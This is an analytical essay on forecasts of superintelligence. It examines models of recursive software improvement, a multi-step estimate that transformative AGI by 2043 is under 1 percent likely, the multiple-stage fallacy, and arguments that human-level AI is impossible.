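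The general measure is r, the number of times software capability doubles when the total research ever done on it doubles. Each doubling of capability needs 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last, but twice as many AI researchers are available to do it, so it takes 2^(1/r) / 2 times as long. If r is 1, this ratio is 1 and the doublings come at a steady pace. They speed up if r is greater than 1 and slow down if it is less.

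Yudkowsky's 1996 argument for a speed explosion is the extreme case. He supposed that computing speed doubles after every two years of research, as the researchers experience them. Once AI systems running on those computers do the research, the first doubling takes two calendar years, the next takes one, and the next takes six months, so the whole infinite series takes four years. He effectively assumed that research never gets harder, which makes r infinite.

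Eth and Davidson also gave examples in which the first doubling takes a month. If r is 0.7, each doubling takes 35 percent longer than the last, and software capability increases about 30-fold in a little under a year. If r is 3, each doubling takes 63 percent as long as the last, so the second takes 19 days and the fifth takes less than 5 days.

By the same calculation, ten doublings, or roughly a thousandfold increase, take 80 days when r is 3 and about 4.4 years when r is 0.7. The slower case is not an intelligence explosion, but it easily meets Chalmers's limit of "within decades". So r matters a great deal for Nielsen's event B, which requires rapid self-improvement, but less for whether superintelligence arrives within a century.

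Neither result shows that a thousandfold increase would be enough for superintelligence. Software "doubles" in this sense when improvements raise the AI systems' total cognitive output as much as doubling their efficiency would. A thousandfold increase could therefore mean a thousand times as many researchers of the same quality, and Hutter's question about speed also applies to numbers. Eth and Davidson expected better software to make systems more capable as well as more numerous, but their simple model includes only efficiency.

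### Estimates of r

People have done nearly all AI research so far, so researchers can estimate r by comparing the growth of human research effort with the growth of software efficiency. For algorithms in general, Eth and Davidson found a median improvement of 28 percent a year on problems with large datasets. They estimated that research effort had grown by about 7 percent a year, which puts r at roughly 4, but they advised treating that figure with particular caution. Most of their other values came from Epoch AI. The last column shows the result of applying the formula to each value.

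| Field | Central estimate of r | Time for each doubling, compared with the last |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 | 119% |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | 94% |
| Image recognition | 1.4 | 82% |
| Reinforcement learning (data efficiency) | 1.6 | 77% |
| Boolean satisfiability solvers | 3.5 | 61% |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 | 59% |

Eth and Davidson considered image recognition more relevant to advanced AI than the other fields Epoch AI had studied. Epoch's estimate of r for image recognition is quite uncertain, with a 5 percent chance that r is below 0.8 and a 5 percent chance that it is above 2.4. A bell curve on a logarithmic scale that roughly matches those figures gives about an 84 percent chance that r is above 1. That probability describes past research on image recognition, and applying it to future AI systems requires several more assumptions.

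Some of these assumptions would raise the estimate. Developers also improve AI systems after training, for example by giving them better tools, and these gains multiply the gains from better training algorithms. Eth and Davidson thought this might increase r by up to a factor of two. They thought new capabilities, which efficiency figures don't fully capture, could plausibly double it again. Their best guess for r under recent conditions was about 1 to 4.

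They then lowered it to between 0.5 and 2, because the historical improvements had come while computing power was growing quickly. Researchers may have found better algorithms mainly because they could run more and larger experiments each year. Some algorithms may also work only at scales that nobody could try before, so new hardware would have kept making easy discoveries possible.

Eth and Davidson concluded that a software intelligence explosion was "at least decently likely" if hardware stayed constant and people didn't prevent it, but said nobody could be confident either way. Their range of 0.5 to 2 for r implies roughly a 50 percent chance that r is above the threshold of 1, assuming the spread is symmetrical in proportional terms, since the range runs from half the threshold to twice it. The range of 1 to 4, before the adjustment for fixed hardware, would give a much higher probability.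 That adjustment therefore affects the answer more than any of the measurements, and it is largely a judgement.

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* criticises this whole approach. It accepts that some evidence suggests increasing returns to software research, but calls the data weak and the models misspecified, and recommends targeted experiments. This criticism seems right, because the figures in the table range from 0.8 to about 4, which includes the threshold. Such data can justify rejecting a probability close to 0 or 1, but they do little to distinguish 30 percent from 70 percent.

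### Fixed hardware and training time

Hutter had thought an intelligence explosion implausible without more computing power, even if algorithms improved. Eth and Davidson gave several reasons to think that AI researchers could work around limited computing power. More efficient software reduces the computation each experiment needs, so the same hardware can run more experiments. OpenAI had predicted some properties of its language model GPT-4 from systems trained with less than a thousandth of the computation, which suggests that small experiments can sometimes replace large ones. AI researchers could also check their designs more carefully and stop unpromising experiments early.

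These workarounds are plausible, but they depend on small experiments predicting the results that matter. GPT-4 was larger than the earlier systems but built on similar principles. A radically new method might behave differently at full size, in which case AI researchers would still need the large experiments.

Training an AI system takes far more computation than running a copy of it, so the hardware used for training could afterwards run an enormous number of copies. Eth and Davidson expected these copies to do the work of millions of leading human researchers, and speculated that the extra labour might reduce the doubling time for software efficiency from about six months to one or two. But the first AI researchers might need thousands of seconds of computation to do what an expert does in one second, in which case ten million copies would be equivalent to only a few thousand experts.

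Training time is another bottleneck, because the largest systems can take months to train. If each generation took two months, there could be at most six in a year, however quickly the AI researchers worked. Eth and Davidson answered that developers could use some of each efficiency gain to shorten training. A 30-fold gain, for example, could cut a new system's training time to a third and leave a tenfold gain for making the system more powerful. If every generation found another 30-fold gain and used it this way, training times would fall from 2 months to 20 days to about a week, and would never add up to more than 3 months.

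Improvements on fixed hardware cannot continue forever, so r must eventually fall to zero. Eth and Davidson saw no reason to think the limit was just above the level of the first systems able to automate AI research. They expected developers to train those systems with far more computation than a human brain performs between birth and adulthood, which would leave a lot of room for efficiency gains.

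They also thought that an explosion was more likely if full automation came early, because people would have used up fewer of the possible improvements by then. Early human-level AI would also leave more of Nielsen's century for superintelligence to follow. Both points complicate any calculation that gives the second step a single probability, because someone whose probability for A is concentrated on early dates should give a higher P(B|A) than someone who expects A late, even if they agree about how r changes over time.

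### Deliberate restraint

Chalmers thought a lack of motivation was the most likely thing to stop the process. Hutter also considered disinclination the most likely obstacle, though not a very likely one. When Chalmers discussed the subject at West Point, the US military academy, the cadets and staff agreed that the US government would not try to prevent human-level AI, because doing so would only make a foreign power more likely to build it first.

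Chalmers suggested that AI+ systems might themselves decline to create more intelligent successors, either because people had designed them that way or because they realised that successors would be against their interests. This would prevent AI++ only if every system capable of creating it declined, or if those that declined could restrain the rest.

Eth and Davidson's estimate leaves out such decisions, so anyone who wants an unconditional probability has to reduce it to account for them. They thought governments might tighten restrictions when progress sped up and relax them when it slowed, as happened with lockdowns during the COVID-19 pandemic. They also suggested that companies could agree not to let AI speed up software progress beyond some limit, such as five times its recent pace, without specific precautions. They estimated that software efficiency was doubling about every six months,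 so under a fivefold limit it could still double about every five weeks and improve a thousandfold in about a year.

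## Ten steps multiplied to less than 1 percent

Putting AI to work in every job would require better software, but also making the chips, building robots for physical work and keeping the factories open through wars and recessions. Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders treated these requirements as separate steps in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), an entry in an Open Philanthropy essay contest about AI. They gave each of ten steps a probability, multiplied them and got 0.4 percent.

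### The event and its steps

The contest was about AI that can perform nearly all valuable tasks at or below the cost of human labor. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders called this "transformative AGI" and set the cost limit at $25 an hour. AI that surpassed every expert but cost $1,000 an hour to run would not qualify, and neither would cheap AI that was excellent at some jobs and useless at others. The deadline for achieving transformative AGI was 2043, twenty years after they wrote.

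Each step's probability is conditional on all the earlier steps succeeding, as the chain rule requires. The last column of the table shows the final answer when only that step's probability is raised by ten percentage points, capped at 100 percent.

| Step | Probability | Product so far | Final answer if this step is raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| People invent the algorithms | 60% | 60% | 0.47% |
| AI learns faster than humans do | 40% | 24% | 0.50% |
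| Running costs fall below $25 an hour | 16% | 3.8% | 0.65% |
| Companies produce good, cheap robots at scale | 60% | 2.3% | 0.47% |
| Chip and power production grows enormously | 46% | 1.1% | 0.49% |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% | 0.74% | 0.46% |
| AI itself doesn't cause a serious delay | 90% | 0.67% | 0.44% |
| War doesn't derail progress | 70% | 0.47% | 0.46% |
| Pandemics don't derail progress | 90% | 0.42% | 0.44% |
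| Economic depression doesn't derail progress | 95% | 0.40% | 0.42% |

No single change of this size brings the answer to 1 percent. Raising all ten steps together brings it to 2.3 percent.

The steps for running costs, learning, and chip and power production lower the estimate the most. Together they multiply to 2.9 percent, while the other seven multiply to 14 percent. Raising the running-cost step to 100 percent and leaving the other figures unchanged would give an overall probability of 2.5 percent. Doing the same for learning alone would give 1.0 percent, and for chip and power production alone, 0.9 percent.

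The last five steps matter less, since the estimate would still be only 1.1 percent without them. Their probabilities are fairly pessimistic, though. They multiply to 38 percent, so Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought there was a 62 percent chance that regulation, war or some other disruption would stop otherwise successful development from meeting the deadline. The war they mainly had in mind was a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, whose factories make most of the world's advanced chips.

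Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought that getting above 10 percent would require unreasonably high probabilities. The ten steps would have to average about 79 percent (as a geometric mean), compared with 58 percent in their own estimate. A more optimistic reader might give 80 percent to each of the first two steps, 60 percent to running costs, and 70 percent each to robots and to chips and power. With the paper's original figures for disruption, that reader would get 7 percent. None of those five figures seems extreme, so the paper's claim of less than 1 percent depends on rejecting some moderate sets of estimates as well as very optimistic ones.

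### What the 0.4 percent leaves open

The estimate does not set an upper limit on the probability of superintelligence by 2043. Bostrom's definition sets no price limit and doesn't require robots in every workplace. A company could build one superintelligent system at enormous expense without satisfying the contest's definition.

As a rough calculation, multiplying only the probabilities of inventing the algorithms (0.6) and avoiding all five disruptions (0.38) gives about 23 percent. Including the learning step lowers this to 9 percent. These are not the paper's estimates for human-level AI, because its disruption probabilities assume that every technical step has succeeded. But Sanders agreed in an online comment that AGI by 2043 was "much, much" more likely than transformative AGI by 2043.

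The estimate depends just as much on the deadline. The paper gives transformative AGI a 41 percent chance by 2100, about a hundred times its figure for 2043. When asked about 2053, Sanders guessed 3 percent "without much thought". He expected the extra ten years to help enormously, because companies could build chip factories, collect training data, make algorithms more efficient and recover from setbacks.

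Allyn-Feuer and Sanders were therefore not especially sceptical about the century as a whole. Their 41 percent is about twice Davidson's central estimate for AGI by 2100 and well inside Nielsen's range for human-level AI within 100 years. They disagree with more optimistic forecasters mainly about how quickly the necessary changes could follow one another.

### Learning from the real world

The Effective Altruism Forum also hosted *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, and a commenter there questioned its 40 percent estimate for fast learning. People learn most physical skills from scratch within ten years, so a twenty-year deadline seemed to leave enough time. AI systems can also practise in parallel. A system that needed 10,000 rounds of practice at a one-hour task, with many copies practising in each round, would finish in a little over a year.

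One author replied that the first suitable algorithms might arrive late. If people invented them in 2038, developers would have only about four years to train systems for nearly every human job. The author also expected practice in the real world to be a bottleneck. AlphaZero, a program that learned games such as Go by playing against itself, could practise quickly because a computer can simulate the game perfectly and tell who has won. Developers of self-driving cars, by contrast, have to send out fleets of vehicles because simulations are imperfect, and they often need people to judge whether the car has done the right thing.

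The author concluded that self-driving AI was learning more slowly than human teenagers. Waymo, which began as a Google project in 2009, has since started selling driverless rides in several American cities. Its long development supports the author's point about real-world practice. It is less helpful as an argument about the effort of teaching every driver, because a company can copy a trained system into each new car instead of starting again, as every teenager must.

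The commenter suggested another route, in which AI systems first learn to do software and hardware research, where developers can speed up much of the practice, and then help to automate physical work. The author accepted this as a possible route, even for a difficult example like teaching children to swim, and was open to raising the 40 percent estimate.

The probabilities of the later steps depend on when the first one happens, as with the step from human-level AI to superintelligence. Suppose people have a 20 percent chance of inventing the algorithms by 2030 and a 40 percent chance of inventing them between then and 2043. If the next four steps have a 20 percent chance of all succeeding in time after an early invention, but only a 1 percent chance after a late one, the five steps together have a probability of 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.044. About nine tenths of that comes from the early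 cases, and the total is about four times the 0.011 that the paper's figures give.

### The cost of an artificial worker

The step on running costs has the lowest probability in the chain. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders compared the computation that AGI might need with that of a human brain, and concluded that software and hardware together would have to become at least 100,000 times more cost-efficient. A 100,000-fold improvement would reduce a cost of about $2.5 million an hour to $25 an hour.

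They gave a probability to each combination in a grid of software needs and hardware prices, then added the probabilities of the successful combinations to get 16 percent. That total appears to count combinations that cost exactly $25 an hour as failures. Counting them as successes would raise the total to about 25 percent and the final estimate to 0.6 percent.

The forum commenter thought the paper's estimate of the brain's computation was far too high. As the commenter read it, the estimate required one to ten million arithmetic operations each time a synapse passed on a signal, whereas Bostrom had allowed only five bits per signal. The commenter objected that synapses have many biological functions, so a computer might not have to reproduce all their complexity to do the same work.

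The commenter also said that existing vision systems matched people on a range of measurable tasks with perhaps a millionth of the computation that the paper's estimate implied for the visual cortex. Boston Dynamics robots, the commenter added, moved more competently than small animals while using roughly one operation per synapse. By the paper's estimate, GPT-3 should have behaved like a brain with about 1,000 neurons.

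The author denied that the paper required a precise simulation of neurons or assumed that AI could never be much better than a brain. The commenter accepted part of this and withdrew a complaint that the cost section had ignored the possibility of more efficient AI. But the comparisons with existing machines still count against a high estimate of the brain's computation. They are strongest for vision and movement, where developers can measure performance, and weaker for the ability to learn almost any job.

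Recent rates of progress also make 16 percent look low. At the rates Cotra assumed in 2020, better algorithms and cheaper hardware would cut costs about 49,000-fold over twenty years, which is about half of a 100,000-fold reduction. If algorithms instead improved threefold each year, as in the Astral Codex Ten retrospective, and hardware prices fell at the rate Cotra assumed, costs would fall 100,000-fold in a little over eight years, or by about 2031.

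That calculation assumes that savings in training carry over to running a finished system. Developers may use the savings to build larger models instead, and the newer, threefold rate may not last. Still, it would have to fall by more than half (on a logarithmic scale) for costs to miss the target in 2043. METR's finding that AI systems can now do tasks that take people hours is better evidence for the first step than anyone had in 2023, though it does little to show whether companies will produce cheap robots or enough chips.

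### Yudkowsky's multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky coined the term "multiple-stage fallacy" for making almost any event look improbable by listing many stages it must pass through, giving each a moderate probability and multiplying the probabilities. His main example was a 2015 estimate by the statistician Nate Silver, who described six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination for president. An even chance at each stage gave a probability of about 2 percent, but Trump won the nomination the next year.

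*The multiple stage fallacy*, a forum post that reproduces Yudkowsky's text, lists the failure to use conditional probabilities as the first mistake. Someone estimating the probability of the last stage has to imagine that Trump has already survived the others, and ask what that would show about his support. Yudkowsky thought that even people who know this rule in principle don't change their minds enough when the successes are only hypothetical.

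Suppose a candidate must survive six stages and has a 20 percent chance of having lasting support. A candidate with lasting support has a 95 percent chance of surviving each stage, and one without it has a 40 percent chance. The probability of surviving all six is 0.2 × 0.95⁶ + 0.8 × 0.4⁶, or 15 percent. The probability of surviving the first stage is 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.51, and raising that to the sixth power gives only 1.8 percent. This is too low because a candidate who has survived five stages almost certainly has lasting support, so the chance of surviving the sixth is 92 percent, not 51 percent.

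The second mistake Yudkowsky describes is leaving out alternative routes, so that the chain includes steps that aren't necessary. The third is avoiding probabilities close to 1. *Multiple stage fallacy*, on the math and AI explainer site Arbital, illustrates the third mistake with the prediction markets of March 2016, which gave Trump about a 75 percent chance of the nomination. That required something like an 80 percent chance of winning enough delegates and then a 90 percent chance of getting through the party convention. Someone who had read about overconfidence might have distrusted the 90 percent and lowered it, even though the market's overall figure depended on it.

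Nielsen's anonymous commenter had described a similar problem with standard limits for each step. Critics have also applied the idea to other chains, such as Joe Carlsmith's six-step estimate of the danger from power-seeking AI.

### Whether the fallacy applies

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders discussed the fallacy in the paper. In a reply to another reader of *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, they agreed that AI progress, running costs and the growth of manufacturing were "massively correlated". They said they had allowed for this by making their 46 percent for chips and power conditional on the earlier steps succeeding. Their unconditional figure would have been much lower.

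The first forum commenter thought the chain still left out how success in one area could make up for weakness in another. The commenter's analogy was estimating the chance that the sum of five random quantities will be above average. If every quantity had to be above average, the chance would be 1 in 32, but one large value can make up for several small ones, so the actual chance is one half. Very efficient algorithms could make up for expensive chips in the same way, and would also reduce the number of chips needed.

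The author replied that the figures were "cascading conditional probabilities", which answers the charge of treating the steps as independent. But 46 percent may still be too low for a world in which the algorithms already exist, AI learns faster than people, and an AI worker costs less than $25 an hour. Companies in that world would expect enormous profits from every new chip factory, although they would still need time to build it.

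The start of the chain also seems to involve some double counting. When the commenter asked what the 60 percent referred to, the author described algorithms that could learn nearly any human task "with realistic amounts of time and compute". But the second step is about learning time, and the third is about the cost of computation. If the first step already requires realistic amounts of both, its success should make the next two much more likely. Raising their probabilities to 80 and 40 percent would bring the final estimate to 2.0 percent.

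In the same exchange, the author said that the small product came from uncertainty about the future, since the separate figures ranged only from 16 to 95 percent. The author thought the commenter was the one making confident claims, by treating the algorithms and rapid self-improvement as very likely. This is partly right, because a person who expects ten uncertain things to happen together needs a reason. But an estimate of 0.4 percent still means being 99.6 percent sure that transformative AGI won't arrive by 2043.

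### How splitting an event changes people's estimates

Some psychological research supports the use of chains. In a 1974 paper quoted in Farnam Street's *Mental Model*, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman discussed why people are too optimistic about plans in which every part must succeed. A complex system such as a nuclear reactor can be likely to fail even when each component is reliable, because it has so many components.

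The same 1974 paper describes an experiment by the psychologist Maya Bar-Hillel, in which people chose between bets. One was on drawing a red marble from a bag in which half the marbles were red. Another was on drawing red seven times in a row from a bag in which 90 percent were red, with each marble returned before the next draw. Most people preferred the second bet, although its probability is 0.9⁷, or 48 percent. They seem to have started from 90 percent and not reduced it enough. Someone who directly estimates how likely transformative AGI is to arrive could make the same mistake, and multiplying the probabilities of the steps would correct it.

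Other experiments have found that the way an event is divided changes how likely people think it is. Tversky and Derek Koehler (1994) asked Stanford students about causes of death. One group gave natural causes a 58 percent probability. Another group estimated the probabilities of heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and their answers added up to 73 percent. Mentioning particular causes apparently made people think of causes they would otherwise have overlooked.

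Unusual examples can have the opposite effect. Steven Sloman and colleagues (2004) found that people gave a lower probability to death from "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis or any other disease" than to death from disease, although both descriptions cover the same deaths. The examples seem to have drawn attention away from more common diseases.

These studies divided an event into different kinds rather than the successive steps of a chain, so they apply most directly to the paper's last five steps, which are kinds of disruption. Listing regulation, war, pandemics and depression separately could make disruption seem more likely than a single question would, or less likely if people find some of the items far-fetched. The experiments therefore give no general rule for adjusting the 0.4 percent.

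People can also exaggerate the probability of an event by listing many ways it could happen. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes this as the mirror image of the mistake Yudkowsky identified. Suppose an event has ten independent routes, each with a true probability of 2 percent. The chance that at least one succeeds is 18 percent. If someone finds 2 percent suspiciously low and gives each route 10 percent instead, that chance rises to 65 percent. Adding alternative routes to a chain improves the estimate only if the probabilities given to those routes are reasonable.

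### Best guesses and wide uncertainty

A product can mislead even when nobody has forgotten a route or made a mistake about conditional probabilities. The best-known example is the Drake equation, which estimates N, the number of detectable civilisations in the Milky Way, by multiplying seven factors:

N = R\* × f_p × n_e × f_l × f_i × f_c × L

Here R\* is the number of stars that form each year, f_p is the fraction with planets, and n_e is the number of habitable planets in each such system. The next three factors are the fraction of habitable planets that develop life, the fraction of planets with life that develop intelligence, and the fraction of intelligent civilisations that people could detect. L is the number of years such a civilisation remains detectable. Published values of N range from 3 × 10⁻⁴ to 10⁸.

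Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, objected to using a single best guess for each factor because this treats the guess as certain. They imagined that nine factors determine whether a star has a civilisation, and that each is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 0.2. The average of each factor is 0.1, so the product of the averages is one in a billion. Treating that product as certain gives a galaxy of 100 billion stars an average of 100 civilisations and a 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴ chance of having none.

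When they drew the nine factors at random many times, the galaxy was empty in 21 percent of cases. The average number of civilisations was still 100, but a few very high draws accounted for much of it. In half of the draws, the expected number would be below about nine. A similar method applied to the published estimates of the real factors gave about a 30 percent chance that humans are alone in the galaxy.

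Uncertainty doesn't always lower an estimate. The number of civilisations can be very large, so its average can be large even if the chance of zero is high. Superintelligence either arrives by a given date or it doesn't, and the average probability is what matters for a bet. If the errors in different steps are independent, multiplying the average probabilities of the steps gives the correct answer.

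Many people instead use the value that seems most typical, which can be much lower than the average. Suppose a project has three necessary steps, and each step's probability is equally likely to be 0.01, 0.1 or 1. A forecaster who takes the middle value each time gets 0.1³, or 0.1 percent. The average for each step is (0.01 + 0.1 + 1) / 3 = 0.37, so if the three are independent, the correct answer is 0.37³, or about 5 percent. If one unknown fact determines whether the steps are all hard, all middling or all easy, the answer is (0.01³ + 0.1³ + 1³) / 3, or about 33 percent.

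Allyn-Feuer and Sanders avoided the first of these errors for running costs, since their grid gave weight to very cheap and very expensive outcomes. The second is harder to avoid. If intelligence requires much less computation than they thought, running costs would fall, training would be faster and the world would need fewer new chip factories. The steps that contribute most to their low answer would then all become easier at once.

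## Arguments that superintelligence is very unlikely or impossible

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders got their very low figure by combining ten uncertain steps with a deadline twenty years away. Other authors have offered single arguments that, if correct, would make superintelligence unlikely in any century. Experts who answer "never" when surveyed about human-level AI presumably have a similar argument in mind. Nielsen thought a very low figure required a deep insight into why the event won't happen, and these arguments are attempts to supply one.

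### An argument from being human

Pereira (2017), in *An Anthropic Argument against the Future Existence of Superintelligent Artificial Intelligence*, drew his conclusion from the fact that he and his readers are human. Anthropic reasoning uses the fact that a person exists as one kind of observer, and not another, as evidence about the world. Pereira started from Bostrom's self-sampling assumption, under which people should reason as if they were random samples from a group of observers called their reference class.

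Suppose 95 percent of people have one variant of a gene that slightly affects colour vision, and 5 percent have another. Someone who knows their own variant, but not which variant most people have, should be 95 percent confident that theirs is the more common one. So a fact about one person is evidence about everyone else.

Pereira also needed to count observers who don't exist yet. He borrowed an example from the philosopher John Leslie, in which three people receive emeralds in one century and 5,000 receive them in a later one. A recipient who doesn't know which century it is should bet on the later one, because if every recipient does so, 5,000 win and three lose.

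Animals complicate this reasoning because they vastly outnumber people. If many of them are conscious, a randomly chosen observer would probably not be human. Pereira responded by weighting each moment of experience by the size of the mind that has it, so that a human counts for more than a mouse. He compared this with the Earth's surface, where water is more typical than land even though there are more countries than oceans. He admitted that nobody knows whether the total of human experience outweighs that of other animals.

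He then applied the weighted rule to superintelligence in Chalmers's demanding sense, AI++. If people built one such machine, many more would probably follow, and their enormous minds would have most of the conscious experience that ever occurs. A random sample of experience would then almost certainly belong to a superintelligence. Since his readers are human, Pereira concluded that superintelligent minds probably never become dominant, which makes it less likely that anyone will create them.

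A small example shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose that civilisations either almost never build superintelligence or usually do, and that someone initially gives each possibility a 50 percent chance. In the first case, half of all conscious experience is at the human level. In the second, only a thousandth of it is. After taking into account that they are human, this person's probability that civilisations usually build superintelligence is

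0.5 × 0.001 / (0.5 × 0.001 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.002, or 0.2 percent.

Pereira gave no probability of his own and claimed only that the argument should reduce people's confidence. He thought it also made human-level AI less likely, because progress might stop before that level, but that the probability of human-level AI could still be above 50 percent.

The argument limits the share of conscious experience that belongs to superintelligent minds across the whole universe and all of time, so it doesn't limit what could happen on one planet in one century. If people built a superintelligence that transformed the world and stopped working a hundred years later, it would hardly affect that share. A superintelligence with no conscious experience wouldn't count at all. Pereira considered this possibility by discussing John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment meant to show that a computer manipulates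 symbols without understanding them. He replied that neurons also fire without understanding anything, yet brains are conscious. His reply is a reason to think machines could be conscious, but the argument works only if superintelligent machines actually would be.

### Objections to the sampling rule

Many philosophers reject the self-sampling assumption in favour of the self-indication assumption, under which a person's existence is evidence for theories with more observers. In the example, suppose there is one unit of human-level experience in either case, out of a total of 2 units if civilisations almost never build superintelligence and 1,000 if they usually do. The self-indication assumption makes the second case 500 times more likely relative to the first, because it contains 500 times as much experience. Being human makes it 500 times less likely, so the two effects cancel and the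 probability returns to 50 percent.

The self-indication assumption also has an awkward consequence. If one theory predicts a trillion times as many observers as another, someone who accepts the assumption would be almost certain that the first theory is true before anyone had made any astronomical observations. Philosophers haven't agreed on which rule to use, so nobody should be very confident in a conclusion that depends on choosing one.

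The reference class is another weak point. If it includes only people who don't yet know whether anyone will build superintelligence, being one of them is no surprise whether or not it gets built, and the argument has no effect. Pereira chose the widest class, all conscious observers at all times. Commenters on *The Singularity Is Far* had questioned similar reasoning years earlier. One pointed out that unconscious things are far more common than conscious ones, which would seem to make it extremely unlikely that anyone is aware of existing. He thought reasoning that made an obvious fact look so improbable "cast itself into doubt".

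Pereira can answer that example, because his rule gives no weight to things without experience. But he introduced the weighting because humans would be untypical observers without it. The unweighted rule predicts that an observer will probably be some other animal, which is wrong for every human who applies it. If the rule had to be adjusted to fit known animals, its prediction about machines nobody has built is much less convincing.

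### Modelling a complex system

Landgrebe and Smith claim to have found a mathematical reason why human-level AI is impossible. They presented it in their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, first published in 2022. They restated it and answered objections in *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026).

Landgrebe and Smith argue that computers run algorithms, and that every algorithm implements a mathematical model. Human intelligence, they say, is the product of a complex system, meaning one that evolves, exchanges energy with its surroundings and behaves differently in different contexts. They hold that mathematics can describe such systems only partly and for limited purposes. They conclude that no program can reproduce human intelligence, and that faster computers won't help because they would still lack the necessary model. *Why machines do not understand* (Landgrebe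 and Smith, 2023), an earlier reply to a critic, compares the best that machines can do to a weather forecast, which imitates the weather only in part.

The argument's technical core is ergodicity. A process is ergodic if following one example of it for long enough gives the same average as looking at many examples at once. Landgrebe and Smith illustrate a non-ergodic process with a gamble described by the physicist Ole Peters. In each round, a player's wealth is multiplied by 1.5 or by 0.6, with equal probability. The average result is (1.5 + 0.6) / 2 = 1.05, a gain of 5 percent per round. But for a player who wins as often as they lose, the effect is equivalent to multiplying their wealth by √(1.5 × 0.6), or about 0.95, each round. After 100 rounds, the average over all possible players is about 130 times the starting amount, but the typical player has about half of 1 percent left, so the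 average is a poor prediction for almost every player.

Machine learning depends on a similar assumption. The usual mathematical guarantees that a system trained on one set of examples will do well on new ones apply only if both sets come from the same distribution. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human life keeps producing situations outside the training distribution, so good results in training don't guarantee good performance later.

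This is a real limitation, but it shows only that success isn't guaranteed, not that a system must fail. People also learn from a limited past and have to act in a changing world. Landgrebe and Smith agree that human brains manage this, and they describe their position as a version of strict materialism, so they don't attribute the ability to anything beyond physics. An unpredictable environment therefore can't by itself prevent a physical system from being intelligent, and their argument has to rely on the claim that computers lack something brains have.

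Landgrebe and Smith consider two theoretical objections to that claim. The first is the mathematical proof that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function over a limited range of inputs. They reply that this doesn't show that training would find the right network, or that human behaviour is a fixed function. The second is that brains obey physical laws and a computer could simulate those laws. They reply that a simulation would need the initial state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles, which nobody could measure. Both replies are reasonable rebuttals to arguments that human-level AI must be achievable, but neither shows that it is impossible.

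### Rapaport's reply

In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, the computer scientist William Rapaport (2023) distinguished two claims that he thought the book conflated. The first is that mathematicians currently know no way to model complex systems, and the second is that no such way can exist.

Only the second claim would make human-level AI impossible, and Rapaport found no proof of it. The book gives the halting problem as an example of mathematical impossibility. Alan Turing proved that no program can determine whether every possible program will eventually stop, by showing that assuming such a program exists leads to a contradiction. Landgrebe and Smith offer no comparable proof about brains. They rely partly on the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg, who in their account ruled out the necessary revolution in mathematics. Rapaport pointed out that prehistoric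 hunter-gatherers couldn't have imagined calculus either.

Rapaport also questioned whether AI needs a complete model. Landgrebe and Smith require machines to predict accurately in natural environments, but humans don't do this. A self-driving car can be imperfect as long as it has fewer serious accidents than human drivers. Engineers built steam engines, which Landgrebe and Smith class as complex systems, without a complete mathematical account of them. Rapaport added that an intelligent system may even need to ignore most of its surroundings, as animals do, because it would otherwise have too much information to act on.

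The reply is even stronger for superintelligence, which doesn't have to resemble a human mind. Chess programs, for example, don't reproduce what happens in a grandmaster's brain.

Landgrebe and Smith don't supply the missing proof in their 2026 paper. They write that they "do not think" the human mind can create mathematics that fully models complex systems, which is a judgement about future mathematicians. They also accept that a simulation might be possible in principle, and say their objection is about whether the models can be obtained in practice.

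Much of the paper is about benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare AI systems. OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, after an audit of 138 problems that a strong model had often failed. The audit found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of them, and signs that several models had seen some of the solutions in training. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that such flaws in benchmarks don't prove their thesis. A bad test can't establish whether an ability is present or absent.

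The paper does make a testable prediction that machines will fail on constantly renewed problems that are absent from their training material. Its own evidence doesn't fit this very well. SWE-bench Pro includes problems from private code that developers couldn't have trained their models on, and leading models solved about 23 percent of them when it was released in 2025. They had scored over 70 percent on the older test, partly because its problems were easier. But a system that could only repeat what it had seen would have scored close to zero on the new problems.

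### A proof about learning from data

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, offer a formal proof intended to show that creating human-like AI by machine learning is intractable, meaning that the time or data required grows so quickly with the size of the problem that success is impossible in practice. For a problem of size n = 100, a method that takes n³ steps needs a million, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10³⁰.

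Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer called Dr. Ingenia who can collect unlimited, error-free examples of situations and of what people do in them. She may use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. Her task is to find a program, below a certain length, that chooses a human-like action slightly more often than random guessing would. She needs only a non-negligible chance of success. They argue that real engineers face a task at least as hard as hers, because real engineers have worse data and higher standards.

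The proof links her task to one that the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara had already proved hard. In that task, someone receives a supply of inputs, each labelled 0 or 1, and has to work out whether a short program can predict every label or no short program can do noticeably better than guessing. One of the two is guaranteed to be true. If Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method that worked on any data, she could run it on these examples and test the resulting program on new ones. A program that beat guessing would show that the labels were predictable. Her method would therefore solve Hirahara's problem quickly. Most computer scientists believe nobody can do this, so they would conclude that no such learning method exists.

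Van Rooij and colleagues infer that any AI system built in the next few decades is "astronomically unlikely" to be anything like a human mind. They call existing systems "decoys" that seem human only until someone tests them rigorously.

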